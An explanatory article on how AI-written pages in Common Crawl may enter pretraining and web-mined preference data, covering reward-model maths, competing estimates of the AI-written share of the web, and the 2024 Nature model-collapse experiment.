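# AI-generated text in web crawls and its effect on preference data mined from the web

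## Web crawls, preference data and the loop between models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous quantities of text, and the public web is the largest source. Since late 2022, people have also been publishing the output of these models on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that by August 2026 about 24 percent of the pages a crawler could reach contained text that a language model had written or edited. Developers who copy the web to train a new model therefore also copy the output of older models.

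Web pages also contain votes, edits and replies, which show what readers thought of a text. Developers use these records to train models to recognize which of two answers is better. If older models generated some of this material, a new model may learn both its writing style and its preferences from them.

### From web pages to training text

A web crawl is a bulk copy of public web pages, made by software that saves a page, follows its links, and saves the pages it finds there. The largest open crawl comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that releases a new archive nearly every month; the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the crawler ran from 7 to 20 August and saved 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). About a third of the addresses, some 0.7 billion, had appeared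 in no earlier crawl. Some of these may lead to old pages, but with so many new addresses, a change in how people write for the web can show up in the archive within weeks.

Developers don't train models on the raw archive. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually full counts for the processing that comes before training. The developers took 104 Common Crawl archives, the latest from the end of 2024, extracted the readable text from the code of each page, and then removed some of it.

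| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rules against spam, adult sites, odd lengths, heavy repetition and languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of long passages that recur across pages | 9.7 billion |

When the developers removed copies (deduplication), they kept the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-identical documents. If somebody had lightly revised an old page with a chatbot, and the two versions were close enough to count as copies, the developers kept the revised version.

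After deduplication, the Olmo developers scored every page for quality with a small classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. They then dropped low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones. For example, one curve in the report discards the bottom 40 percent and uses the top 5 percent seven times. The examples of good text used to train the classifier included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, so chatbot prose helped define a good web page before any human raters were consulted.

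It is uncertain how far this tilts the selection toward chatbot-like pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that filters of this type work mainly by removing bad pages, and that the pages they keep do not much resemble the good examples. It also found that these classifiers respond to features unrelated to quality, such as length. Common Crawl supplied 76.1 percent of the text used in the Olmo models' main training.

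That training consists of next-token prediction. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The calculation includes no measure of whether the text is true or well written, or whether a person or a machine wrote it.

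A model that has only been pretrained continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

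### Preference pairs and reward models

Much of the difference between those two replies comes from training on comparisons. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. The label is relative, so both answers may be wrong and the preferred one merely less bad. Comparisons are popular because, as Lambert notes, both people and models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

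A developer then needs a way to turn these labels into a score for answers that nobody has compared. This is the job of the reward model, usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single number, r, for an answer. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \text{sigmoid}(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

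Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose answer A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters.

The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater chose a and 1.31 if the rater chose b, so an unexpected label changes the scores more than an expected one. With many labels on the same two answers, the gap between their scores settles where the prediction matches the observed frequency. The gap ends up near 1 if 73 of 100 raters pick a, and shrinks to zero if they split evenly.

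The developer can now generate new answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model toward high-scoring answers. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the labels traditionally came from people. The formula has no term for who wrote a and b or who chose between them.

### Why developers look for preferences in existing text

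Human labels are expensive and slow to get. Lambert puts the price of one comparison at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. A contract of about $500,000 counts as small. Delivery typically takes six weeks, and the early batches are used mostly for calibration. The companies that organize raters cannot meet demand, and they serve big or famous customers first. Many new teams use no human data.

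The web, by contrast, is full of comparisons between texts that people have already made for free. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used these comparisons in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early paper from the AI company Anthropic. Because they expected good human interaction data to be expensive, they first trained their preference model (their term for a reward model) on public data from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer forums where users vote on answers), Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had quickly reverted as vandalism. They then trained it on smaller sets of more specific preferences.

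When the final stage had only 500 or 5,000 pairs, large models that had first trained on the web data predicted preferences better than models that had not. Preferences like those in the web data, which are extracted from votes, edits or continuations in existing text, are called corpus-mined preferences. Forum votes have since supplied millions of training pairs.

Mined pairs are not a full substitute for commissioned ones. Lambert stresses that preference data work best when both answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own patterns and errors. Forum answers written by strangers do not show those errors. Askell and colleagues used web data to prepare their preference models for later labels, not to replace those labels. Their base models had also learned mostly from filtered Common Crawl text and books, so web text influenced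 both what these models could write and what their preference models scored highly.

In 2021, models trained on preference data mined from the web were mostly learning from people. Applying the same method to a recent crawl creates a loop between models. A model writes a text, such as an answer to a programming question. A person or a program publishes it, and readers or ranking software then vote on it, link to it, edit it or ignore it. A crawler saves the page, including the vote count if the page shows one. Later, a developer turns the archive into training data for another model, whose output goes through the same steps.

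The two models can come from different companies, and a round of the loop can take a year or more. For example, the Olmo 3 report appeared in December 2025, and its newest crawl dated from the end of 2024. People also discard most of what a chatbot gives them and publish the part they like, so the model output that crawlers collect is not a random sample.

### Three points of entry into preference data

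Ordinary text enters the loop between models only when a model wrote the page. A preference pair can enter it when a model wrote the answers, judged them, or influenced the taste of the person judging them.

When someone posts a chatbot's reply on a forum alongside a human member's reply, readers' votes are still sincere human judgments. But if the chatbot's reply wins, a reward model trained on the pair will give higher scores to whatever features distinguish that reply, including tricks of style. How often this happens depends on how well readers like model text, and they like it fairly well. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific passages with versions that a model had tried to improve. They tended to prefer the model's version, especially for clarity and excitement, though they liked the human original better for a substantial share of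 the passages. The raters disagreed about trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favoring the human text and others strongly favoring the model's.

Whether people prefer AI or human prose depends heavily on who the readers are. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared college-educated general readers with readers who had graduate degrees in creative writing. It reports odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and higher numbers favor the AI text. When the models worked from a prompt alone, general readers favored the AI text on writing quality (1.82), while the trained writers strongly favored human work (0.13). After the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on an author's complete works, the trained writers favored the AI text too (1.87). These results show that human votes can favor model prose without fraud or automation,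 and that one crowd's votes may be a poor guide to another's preferences. The study did not test forum voting, where people also reward speed, humor and being right.

A model can also supply the judgment. Lambert reports that a label from a strong model costs less than a cent, while a human one costs a dollar or more, so developers use model judges on purpose. Other people may use them without saying so. Lambert also cites research showing that language models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models.

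In the example above, human raters choose answer a 73 percent of the time, which gives a score gap of 1 in the reward model. If a fifth of the labels instead come from a model that always picks a, an extreme assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, a wins about 78 percent of the comparisons and the gap grows to about 1.3. The reward model therefore overstates how strongly the human raters prefer a.

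Software also judges text implicitly when it ranks search results. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) studied retrieval models, which pick passages to match a search query. One of them, Contriever, strongly favored human-written passages after training on a human-written collection, scoring +96.4 on the paper's preference index. After training on a model-written version of the same collection, it favored model-written passages, scoring −49.7. According to the paper, a feedback loop could form if developers train such systems on web text without checking where it came from. Passages that search software ranks low get fewer readers and, presumably, fewer votes and links, so this bias could affect preference data even when humans cast every vote.

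Finally, human judges who read chatbot prose every day may come to expect its structure, tone or length, and mark down writing that lacks them. Their labels would then carry a model's influence even when they compare two human-written answers.

It is plausible that exposure to chatbots changes people's taste, but the evidence for this is much weaker, and little of it is direct. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research finding that recommender systems, which suggest videos or products, can change what users want when they are optimized for engagement. The paper also argues that model-written text is already affecting the criteria by which people in AI research assess papers. But those criteria could change without any change in taste if reviewers let a model write their reviews, and the effect would then belong with model-made judgments. Measuring a change in taste would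 require comparing how people with more and less exposure to chatbots choose between the same texts, and ruling out other differences between the groups.

### Two worries

People who write about this loop tend to conflate two worries. One is that later models will write worse or with less variety. The best-known form of this is model collapse, in which successive generations of models trained on model output degrade, losing rare content first. The other worry is that standards for a good answer will drift toward what models produce, whether or not that is better. Visokay and colleagues describe something close to this when they write that earlier models increasingly shape the "conventions, style, and norms" of newer ones.

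Drift and the loss of variety can each occur without the other. A reward model might learn to favor confident answers in bullet points while the language model keeps its wide vocabulary and knowledge of rare facts. A language model might also lose rare facts even though the labels used to train its reward model are sound. Drift can also cause the loss of variety, since a language model trained against a narrow standard will produce less varied text.

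Drift is harder to notice than lost variety. A developer can detect lost variety by testing the model on human text that it has not seen. But if the developer checks for drift with a reward model that has itself drifted, or with a model judge that has the same leanings, the new model will get a good score. More data does not help either. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while labels from models are consistent and biased. Random errors cancel out as labels accumulate, but a shared bias does not shrink.

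A change in standards can be an improvement. If readers choose a model's version of a scientific passage because they can finally follow it, a reward model trained on those choices learns something true about readers. Researchers cannot tell from labels produced inside the loop whether a given shift is an improvement or only reflects familiarity. They need an outside measure, such as judgments people made before chatbots were common, or tasks with answers that can be checked.

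## Measuring the AI-written share of Common Crawl, 2019 to 2026

How much a new model can pick up from older models depends first on how much of the crawl the older models wrote. Nobody can measure this share directly, because web pages rarely record who or what wrote them. Researchers instead use detectors, which are programs that classify text as human-written or AI-written based on its wording. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the share of pages they flag can be well above or below the true share.

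Visokay and colleagues tried to estimate the true share and the detector errors together. They ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives dating from January 2019 to August 2026. They estimated that 23.6 percent of the latest archive was AI-written. If the assumptions of their statistical model hold, there is a 95 percent chance that the true share is between 22.9 and 24.4 percent (the 95 percent credible interval). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

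### The sample

A simple random sample of a crawl would contain few pages from the most heavily linked sites, because there are so few of these sites. The researchers therefore ranked domains (registered site names, such as wordpress.org) by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains that link to a site, and divided the ranking into six tiers. They included all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier, among them Yahoo, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The lowest tier has 90 percent of all domains and about two-fifths of the pages, mostly from small businesses, local organizations and personal sites.

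From each crawl, the researchers drew about 20,000 domains, then a random set of pages from each domain, for an average of 72,000 pages per crawl. This procedure deliberately overrepresents central sites, so they weighted the results by the number of pages of each kind in the full crawl.

The study excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words, after software removed menus and other boilerplate. Only 58 percent of the archived captures meet this threshold. The 24 percent figure is therefore a share of pages with at least a paragraph of real text, which matters a great deal when comparing it with the lower figures from other studies.

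### Correcting for detector errors

The main detector, Open Pangram, is a small language model that the detection company Pangram trained on labeled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. The researchers also ran Binoculars on pages containing English. Binoculars, which needs no labeled examples, uses a pair of language models to measure how predictable a text is, since machine text tends to be more predictable than human text.

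Two numbers describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it rightly leaves unflagged. The flagged pages are a mixture of AI pages that the detector caught and human pages that it flagged by mistake:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true share} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true share})$$

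Solving for the true share gives the correction:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If a detector with a specificity of 99 percent and a sensitivity of 60 percent flags 10 percent of pages, the true AI-written share is 0.09 / 0.59, or about 15 percent. Out of 10,000 pages, models wrote about 1,525. The detector correctly flags 915 of those and wrongly flags 85 of the 8,475 human-written pages, for a total of 1,000 flags.

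When AI text is rare, the estimated share depends heavily on the detector's specificity. If the detector in this example had a specificity of 90 percent, the formula would give a true share of zero, because false positives alone would account for every flag. The denominator measures how much better than chance the detector is. It falls to zero when the detector flags AI and human pages at the same rate, which makes the flags uninformative.

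Visokay and colleagues measured Open Pangram's specificity on the web itself. Thirty of their crawls date from before January 2022, when the web held very little text from capable language models, so they treated flags in those crawls as mistakes. The detector flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the bilingual ones. They had set the cutoff so that it would wrongly flag 1 percent of human text in a standard test collection, so the error rate was much higher on the web. Mistakes tended to cluster on the same domains, which suggests that the detector was reacting to site templates.

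To check that these flags were mistakes, they ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the early pages, using free credits from the company. It flagged two pages, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because no one has a labeled set of recent AI-written web pages. The researchers instead used collections of texts with known authors. Open Pangram detected 72 percent of the AI texts in RAID, a large English collection. In a collection in other languages, it detected only 36 percent, compared with 71 percent for Pangram 4. The researchers excluded texts similar to those Pangram had used to train the open detector. Including them would have raised its apparent sensitivity in English from about 73 to 90 percent and lowered the estimated share of AI text by about a fifth.

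The study's Bayesian model starts with a plausible range, rather than a single value, for each unknown quantity and narrows the ranges to fit the data. It estimates the AI share and the specificity separately for each combination of language group, page length, tier and domain ending, such as .com or .gov. Sensitivity varies only by language group because the labeled collections are too small for finer divisions. Uncertainty about the error rates widens the interval around the final estimate.

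### Where the AI-written pages are

The average conceals large differences between parts of the web.

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| Most central tier | 11.6% |
| Least central tier | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

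These groups overlap, and .com sites have more English pages than most, so Visokay and colleagues also compared the groups as if each had the same mix of other characteristics. This adjustment narrowed the gap between .com and .gov from 23.6 to 18.9 points but barely changed the differences between tiers.

The two least central tiers account for about 79 percent of the growth in the AI share since December 2021. They also contain 70.5 percent of the pages, so they contributed only modestly more than their size would predict. With the mix of pages held fixed, the AI share rose by 24 percentage points in those two tiers and by 16 points in the other four.

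The English figure is fairly stable, falling between 32.2 and 33.6 percent in every version of the analysis that the researchers considered credible. The figure for pages without English varies more, from 13.3 to 18.4 percent. Only Open Pangram scored those pages, and more than half of them are in languages that appear in none of the test collections. The AI texts in the multilingual collection were generated by models from about 2023.

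### How firm the 24 percent is

The credible interval is less than two points wide, but the real uncertainty is larger. After 2021, a detector may flag more pages because more of them contain AI text, or because it makes more mistakes on newer human pages. There is no set of recent pages with known authors that could separate these explanations. Visokay and colleagues therefore let the detectors' error rates shift once, after the control period, and then held them fixed.

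All the versions with such a shift and a trend over time give between 22.3 and 24.2 percent for August 2026. Assuming constant error rates gives 27.7 percent but fits the data much worse. In a pilot on a smaller sample, the researchers let specificity drift from crawl to crawl. This fit about equally well, but the final estimate ranged from 9 to 22 percent depending on how much drift they allowed. They take this as a sign that the data are not enough to answer the question, and they describe the final level as conditional on a single shift.

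In practice, the estimate depends on one detector, Open Pangram, because Binoculars, the intended second check, adds almost nothing. The researchers estimate that the denominator of the correction formula for Binoculars is between −0.06 and 0.04 on web pages, so its flags there are close to random. Binoculars flags only 8 to 13 percent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flags.

The correction for missed text is also smaller in English than the 72 percent sensitivity would produce. For Open Pangram on English pages, the estimated denominator reaches 0.97 in the control period. Specificity cannot exceed 1, so the fitted sensitivity must be at least 97 percent. The later shift lowers it only to somewhat above 90 percent. If the true sensitivity on today's web were closer to 72 percent, the same number of flags would mean that more than 40 percent of English pages contain AI text.

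The early crawls show an error in the other direction. The estimated share was already about 1.9 percent in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release, and rose by 21.7 points by August 2026. Most of that initial 1.9 percent is probably human text that the detector mislabeled and the statistical model failed to correct. The error is too small to undermine the main finding of a large rise, but it is another reason not to rely much on the decimals.

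### All pages and new pages

Other studies give figures from 10 to 50 percent, and much of the spread comes from counting different pages. A stock share is the AI-written fraction of all the pages in a crawl, including pages from 2008 that are still online, while a new-page share covers only recently published pages. The stock share is usually lower because it includes pages written before ChatGPT existed, although people may have since revised some of them with AI.

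*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a study for the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organization. The researchers ran the detector Open Pangram on a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl archives. For July 2026, the detector flagged 10 percent of all sampled pages and 35 percent of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

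If the 35 percent figure also applied to recent pages without a date, and people had written every older page, pages published after ChatGPT's release would make up about 29 percent of the crawl. That calculation is shaky. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* explains in its methodology that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code, and that these are not a random subset. Blogs and news sites usually date their pages, while a plumber's home page may have no date.

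The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that has saved web pages since the 1990s, offers another way to find new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled web addresses by the date the Archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025. They took the longest paragraph from each English page, dropped those under 100 words, and ran the commercial detector Pangram v3 on the rest. By the first half of 2025, the detector classified about 35 percent as AI-generated or AI-assisted. They did not correct for detector errors. A page can also be online for years before the Archive first saves it, which would make the measured share lower than the true share among new pages.

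The highest figure comes from Graphite, a company that helps businesses appear in search results. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), Graphite sampled 55,400 dated English articles and listicles from Common Crawl. Averaging the results of three commercial detectors, it found that the share of new articles that were primarily AI-generated reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025.

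| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | First half of 2025 | 35% |
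| Graphite | New English articles and list-style articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

Graphite's plateau can be consistent with the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found, because a constant AI share of new pages still raises the AI share of all pages as new pages replace old ones. Suppose a crawl starts with no AI text, a fifth of its pages are replaced each year, and models write half of the replacements. The AI share of the crawl is 10 percent after one year, 18 percent after two and about 24 percent after three. It grows more slowly each year because some new AI pages replace older AI pages.

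If the new-page share has been flat since early 2025, growth in the stock share should be slowing by now. Average growth rates for the periods before and after January 2025 cannot show whether it is. Graphite also counts only articles, so the AI-written share of product pages and company sites may still be rising.

In the table, the corrected stock share for English pages in August 2026 is almost as high as the new-page shares from Bestvater and Dolezal. All three figures can be right only if most English pages with a substantial amount of text are recent, if people have used models to revise many old pages, or, in Dolezal's case, if the new-page share has risen since mid-2025. Otherwise, the studies must differ in how readily they label a page as AI text.

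### Why 10 percent and 24 percent differ

The comparison between Bestvater and Visokay is the most informative, because both teams used Open Pangram to study the stock of pages in Common Crawl, a month apart. Visokay's team corrected for detector errors and Bestvater's did not, but the formula shows that this correction changes the estimate far too little to explain the difference between their results.

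The comparison should use English pages on both sides, which puts Bestvater's 10 percent against about 33 percent. (If Bestvater's sample also included bilingual pages, the comparable figure would be about 28 percent instead of 33.) Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of Bestvater's pages from before ChatGPT, which implies a specificity of about 99 percent. Correcting the 10 percent using this specificity and the detector's 72 percent sensitivity on the RAID collection gives 0.09 / 0.71, or about 13 percent. For the corrected share to reach 33 percent, the detector would have to miss more than 70 percent of AI-written pages.

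A bigger part of the gap comes from the choice of pages. Bestvater's team did not set a minimum length, so their sample includes login screens, menus and pages with a line or two of text. If 58 percent of English captures have enough text, 33 percent of those have AI text, and the remaining captures have none, then about 19 percent of all captures have AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag "roughly 13 to 19 percent" of this broader set. They write that this range brackets the 10 percent, but 10 lies below it, so part of the gap remains.

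The rest probably comes from differences in the text each team gave the detector. Visokay's team used only the main text of each page, while Bestvater's team used Common Crawl's own text files, which also contain menus, footers and cookie notices. This extra material may lower an AI-written article's score, since Open Pangram's score reflects how much of a text seems to come from a model.

The cutoffs differed too. Bestvater's team counted a page as AI text if it scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a value they chose to match the results of Pangram 3.3, a commercial detector. Visokay's team set their cutoff on a test collection, and their detector then wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1 percent for Bestvater's. The difference is partly because Visokay's team oversampled central sites, where false flags are common, but their detector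 also wrongly flagged at least 2.5 percent of pages in the less central tiers. Running both procedures on the same pages would show how much the cutoff and the surrounding text each contribute to the difference.

Bestvater's team checked their results by running Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 of their pages, and the two detectors agreed on 96 percent. Because most pages are human, much of that agreement could occur by chance. Two detectors that each flagged 6 percent of pages at random would agree on about 89 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two detectors also come from the same company, and Visokay's team found that Open Pangram and Pangram 4 tend to miss the same texts. Graphite used detectors from three companies and found the same rise and plateau with each, which is better evidence that the trend doesn't depend on one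 company's product.

The higher figures are more relevant to training data. Model developers, such as Olmo 3's, also extract the main text and drop pages of unusual length, so the pages they keep resemble Visokay's more than Bestvater's.

### How AI-written pages differ from human ones

What a model learns from web pages depends on their content, which a page count doesn't measure. Dolezal and colleagues compared the AI and human pages in their sample and found that the AI pages were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning and scored 107 percent higher for positive sentiment. Both measures also rose in months when AI text was more common. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and either factual errors or uniformity of style. With only 33 monthly samples, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, so these results don't show that AI text is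 as accurate or as varied in style as human text.

Bestvater and colleagues counted habits of style directly, which doesn't require a detector. On dated pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and 2026. The construction "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled in frequency but is still rare. Words that chatbots favor, such as "delve" and "tapestry", doubled in frequency, with almost all of the increase happening by early 2024. These counts can't distinguish AI text from the writing of people who have picked up the same habits, but a model trained on the pages learns the habits in either case.

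### From page counts to training text

Developers measure training data in tokens, so a long page counts for more than a short one. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2 percent of pages with 300 words or more contain AI text, about twice the share among pages with fewer than 150 words. If the short, medium and long pages in their sample averaged 100, 220 and 900 words, the 24 percent of pages with AI text would hold about 28 percent of the words.

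The share of words that models wrote could still be lower than 24 percent. A page counts as AI text even if a chatbot only edited it, and detectors poorly estimate how much of a text a model contributed. On a set of essays and scientific texts with known proportions of AI text, the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which a model had written less than a quarter of the tokens.

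A developer's filters change the mixture again. If a filter keeps half of the human pages and 70 percent of the AI pages, an AI share of 24 percent rises to 31 percent. If it keeps half of the human pages but only 30 percent of the AI pages, the share falls to 16 percent. None of the four studies ran a detector on text filtered this way, so the direction of the change is unknown.

Filtering a crawl could raise or lower its AI-written share. AI pages are usually fluent and free of the errors that simple rules catch, and the Olmo quality classifier was trained partly on chatbot conversations. But mass-produced pages may repeat one another closely enough for deduplication to remove them, and a developer who favors well-linked sites would also get less AI text. Search engines already seem to favor human articles. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reports that, according to Graphite,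 people wrote 86 percent of the articles that rank in Google Search. Developers can also use AI detectors as filters, though the detectors make the same errors when used this way.

Page counts are even less informative about preference data. The 500-character minimum excludes most single comments, reviews and short posts, including those on Reddit. Many social media platforms also block crawlers or require a login. When a crawler saves a long comment thread, the detector gives the whole page one score, so a thread in which a chatbot wrote the winning answer and people wrote the other ten may be classified as human-written.

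Dolezal and colleagues expect the growth of AI text to affect pretraining but not the later stages that shape a model's behavior, because developers mostly use newly generated data in those stages. This is reasonable for developers who buy new comparisons from human raters, but it does not hold for those who mine preferences from forum votes or treat the next words of a web page as the standard for a good answer.

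## The 2024 Nature experiment on model collapse

Training on model-written pages may do no harm, even if they make up about a quarter of a crawl. The best-known evidence that it can do harm is a *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small language model, had it write new training text, trained the next model on that text, and continued for nine generations. The later models predicted human writing less well, and some of their output was nonsense.

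The researchers divide model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare content, the tails of the data distribution. In late collapse, the model converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety.

### How the experiment worked

Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million tokens. They then cut this text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens that followed each block. They trained the next model on these continuations, which together formed a dataset as large as the original.

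In one arm of the experiment, each later generation trained only on its predecessor's output, for five epochs (passes through the data). In this regime, called replacement, each generation's data displace the earlier data. In the other arm, the researchers mixed in a random 10 percent of the original text at every generation and trained for ten epochs. They ran each arm five times. Because the arms differ in both the data and the number of epochs, comparing them does not isolate the effect of the original text.

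Human-written text also had some influence on the arm without original data. Each generation of the model produced its continuations from the same human-written blocks, and the researchers used human-written validation text to pick the best-performing model as the base for later generations. They note that collapse could be more pronounced in practice.

### What happened to the models

The measure of performance was perplexity on WikiText-2's test articles, which people wrote and which the researchers kept out of training:

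$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position i. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/34 has a perplexity of 34, the same uncertainty as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

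OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning on the human text and 34 after. The paper shows the values for later generations only in a graph, but its text describes the loss without original data as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Since the first model was already at 34, this presumably means an increase of 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62. At 54, the model gives the correct token about 63 percent as much probability as the first model did, on a geometric average.

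Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe a milder result in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, a critique of this research. In the graph from a 2023 version of the Nature paper, they saw perplexity rise, fall again and level off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's, which would be about 38 to 51. On either reading, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text far better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. When the later models also trained on 10 percent of the original text, Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation, and the perplexity labels on that graph stop at 42.

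The writing deteriorated more visibly. One prompt was a passage about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continued with text about Revival architecture, though it dated one church to both the 18th and the late 19th century. The fifth-generation model listed languages into which something had been translated, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

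Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score the text produced by later generations. Over successive generations, more of this text was highly probable under the first model, but a growing minority of passages was extremely improbable. The researchers interpret these passages as the result of accumulated errors.

### The effect of beam search

Part of the loss of variety may come from how the models generated text. The researchers used five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. A Wikipedia passage can continue in many ways, and beam search favors the most predictable, so even a perfect model would have produced a dataset with less rare content than the original. The researchers' claim that a model with no error would have reproduced the original dataset is therefore doubtful.

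Beam search also tends to produce repetitive text. To check whether repetition caused the collapse, Shumailov and colleagues penalized repeated phrases. Perplexity doubled compared with the original setup, because the models avoided repeats by writing worse continuations. Repetition therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the test doesn't show what would happen without beam search.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, ran that test. Each generation of OPT-125m wrote its text without human prompts, drawing each token at random with the probability the model gave it. Perplexity rose from 47 to 102 in ten generations, so the degradation does not depend on beam search. Le used a smaller training sample, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those in *Nature*. Favoring probable text does speed up the loss of rare words. When Le kept only the half of each generation's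 output that the model found most likely, the training text retained 5 percent of its original coverage of rare words, compared with 57 percent when Le kept a random half.

### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error that build up over generations. They consider the main one to be statistical approximation error, which arises because a finite dataset can miss something by chance. This error would disappear with unlimited data.

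Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data. For example, a single bell curve cannot fit data with two separate peaks, however many samples there are. Functional approximation error arises when the training procedure fails to find the best fit, which can happen even if the model could represent it and the data are unlimited. A more flexible model does not necessarily help, since it can also fit the random noise in its sample more closely and pass it on.

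### The simplest case

The effect of finite samples is easiest to see with a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only two parameters, the mean μ and the variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). The procedure draws M samples from the curve, fits a new curve to them, draws M samples from that one, and repeats. Each fitted curve represents a model, and the samples drawn from it represent the text that model generates.

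The standard method of fitting, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the samples most probable. Its mean is the sample average, x̄, and its variance is the average squared distance of the samples from x̄. This variance is slightly too small on average, because x̄ lies in the middle of its own samples, while the true mean usually does not:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\mu)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\bar{x})^2 + (\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

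The left side averages σ² over many repetitions. The last term, the squared error of the sample average, averages σ²/M. The fitted variance therefore averages σ²(1 − 1/M), and after n generations:

$$E[\sigma_n^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^n \sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls by 1 percent each time. After 100 generations, about 37 percent is left.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects this bias and keeps the expected variance constant across generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still tends to zero with probability 1, because each generation multiplies it by a random factor. Suppose the variance were equally likely to rise or fall by half in each generation. The average factor would be 1, but one rise and one fall would leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. Over many generations, the variance would shrink toward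 zero in almost every run, while a few runs with enormous variance would keep the average constant.

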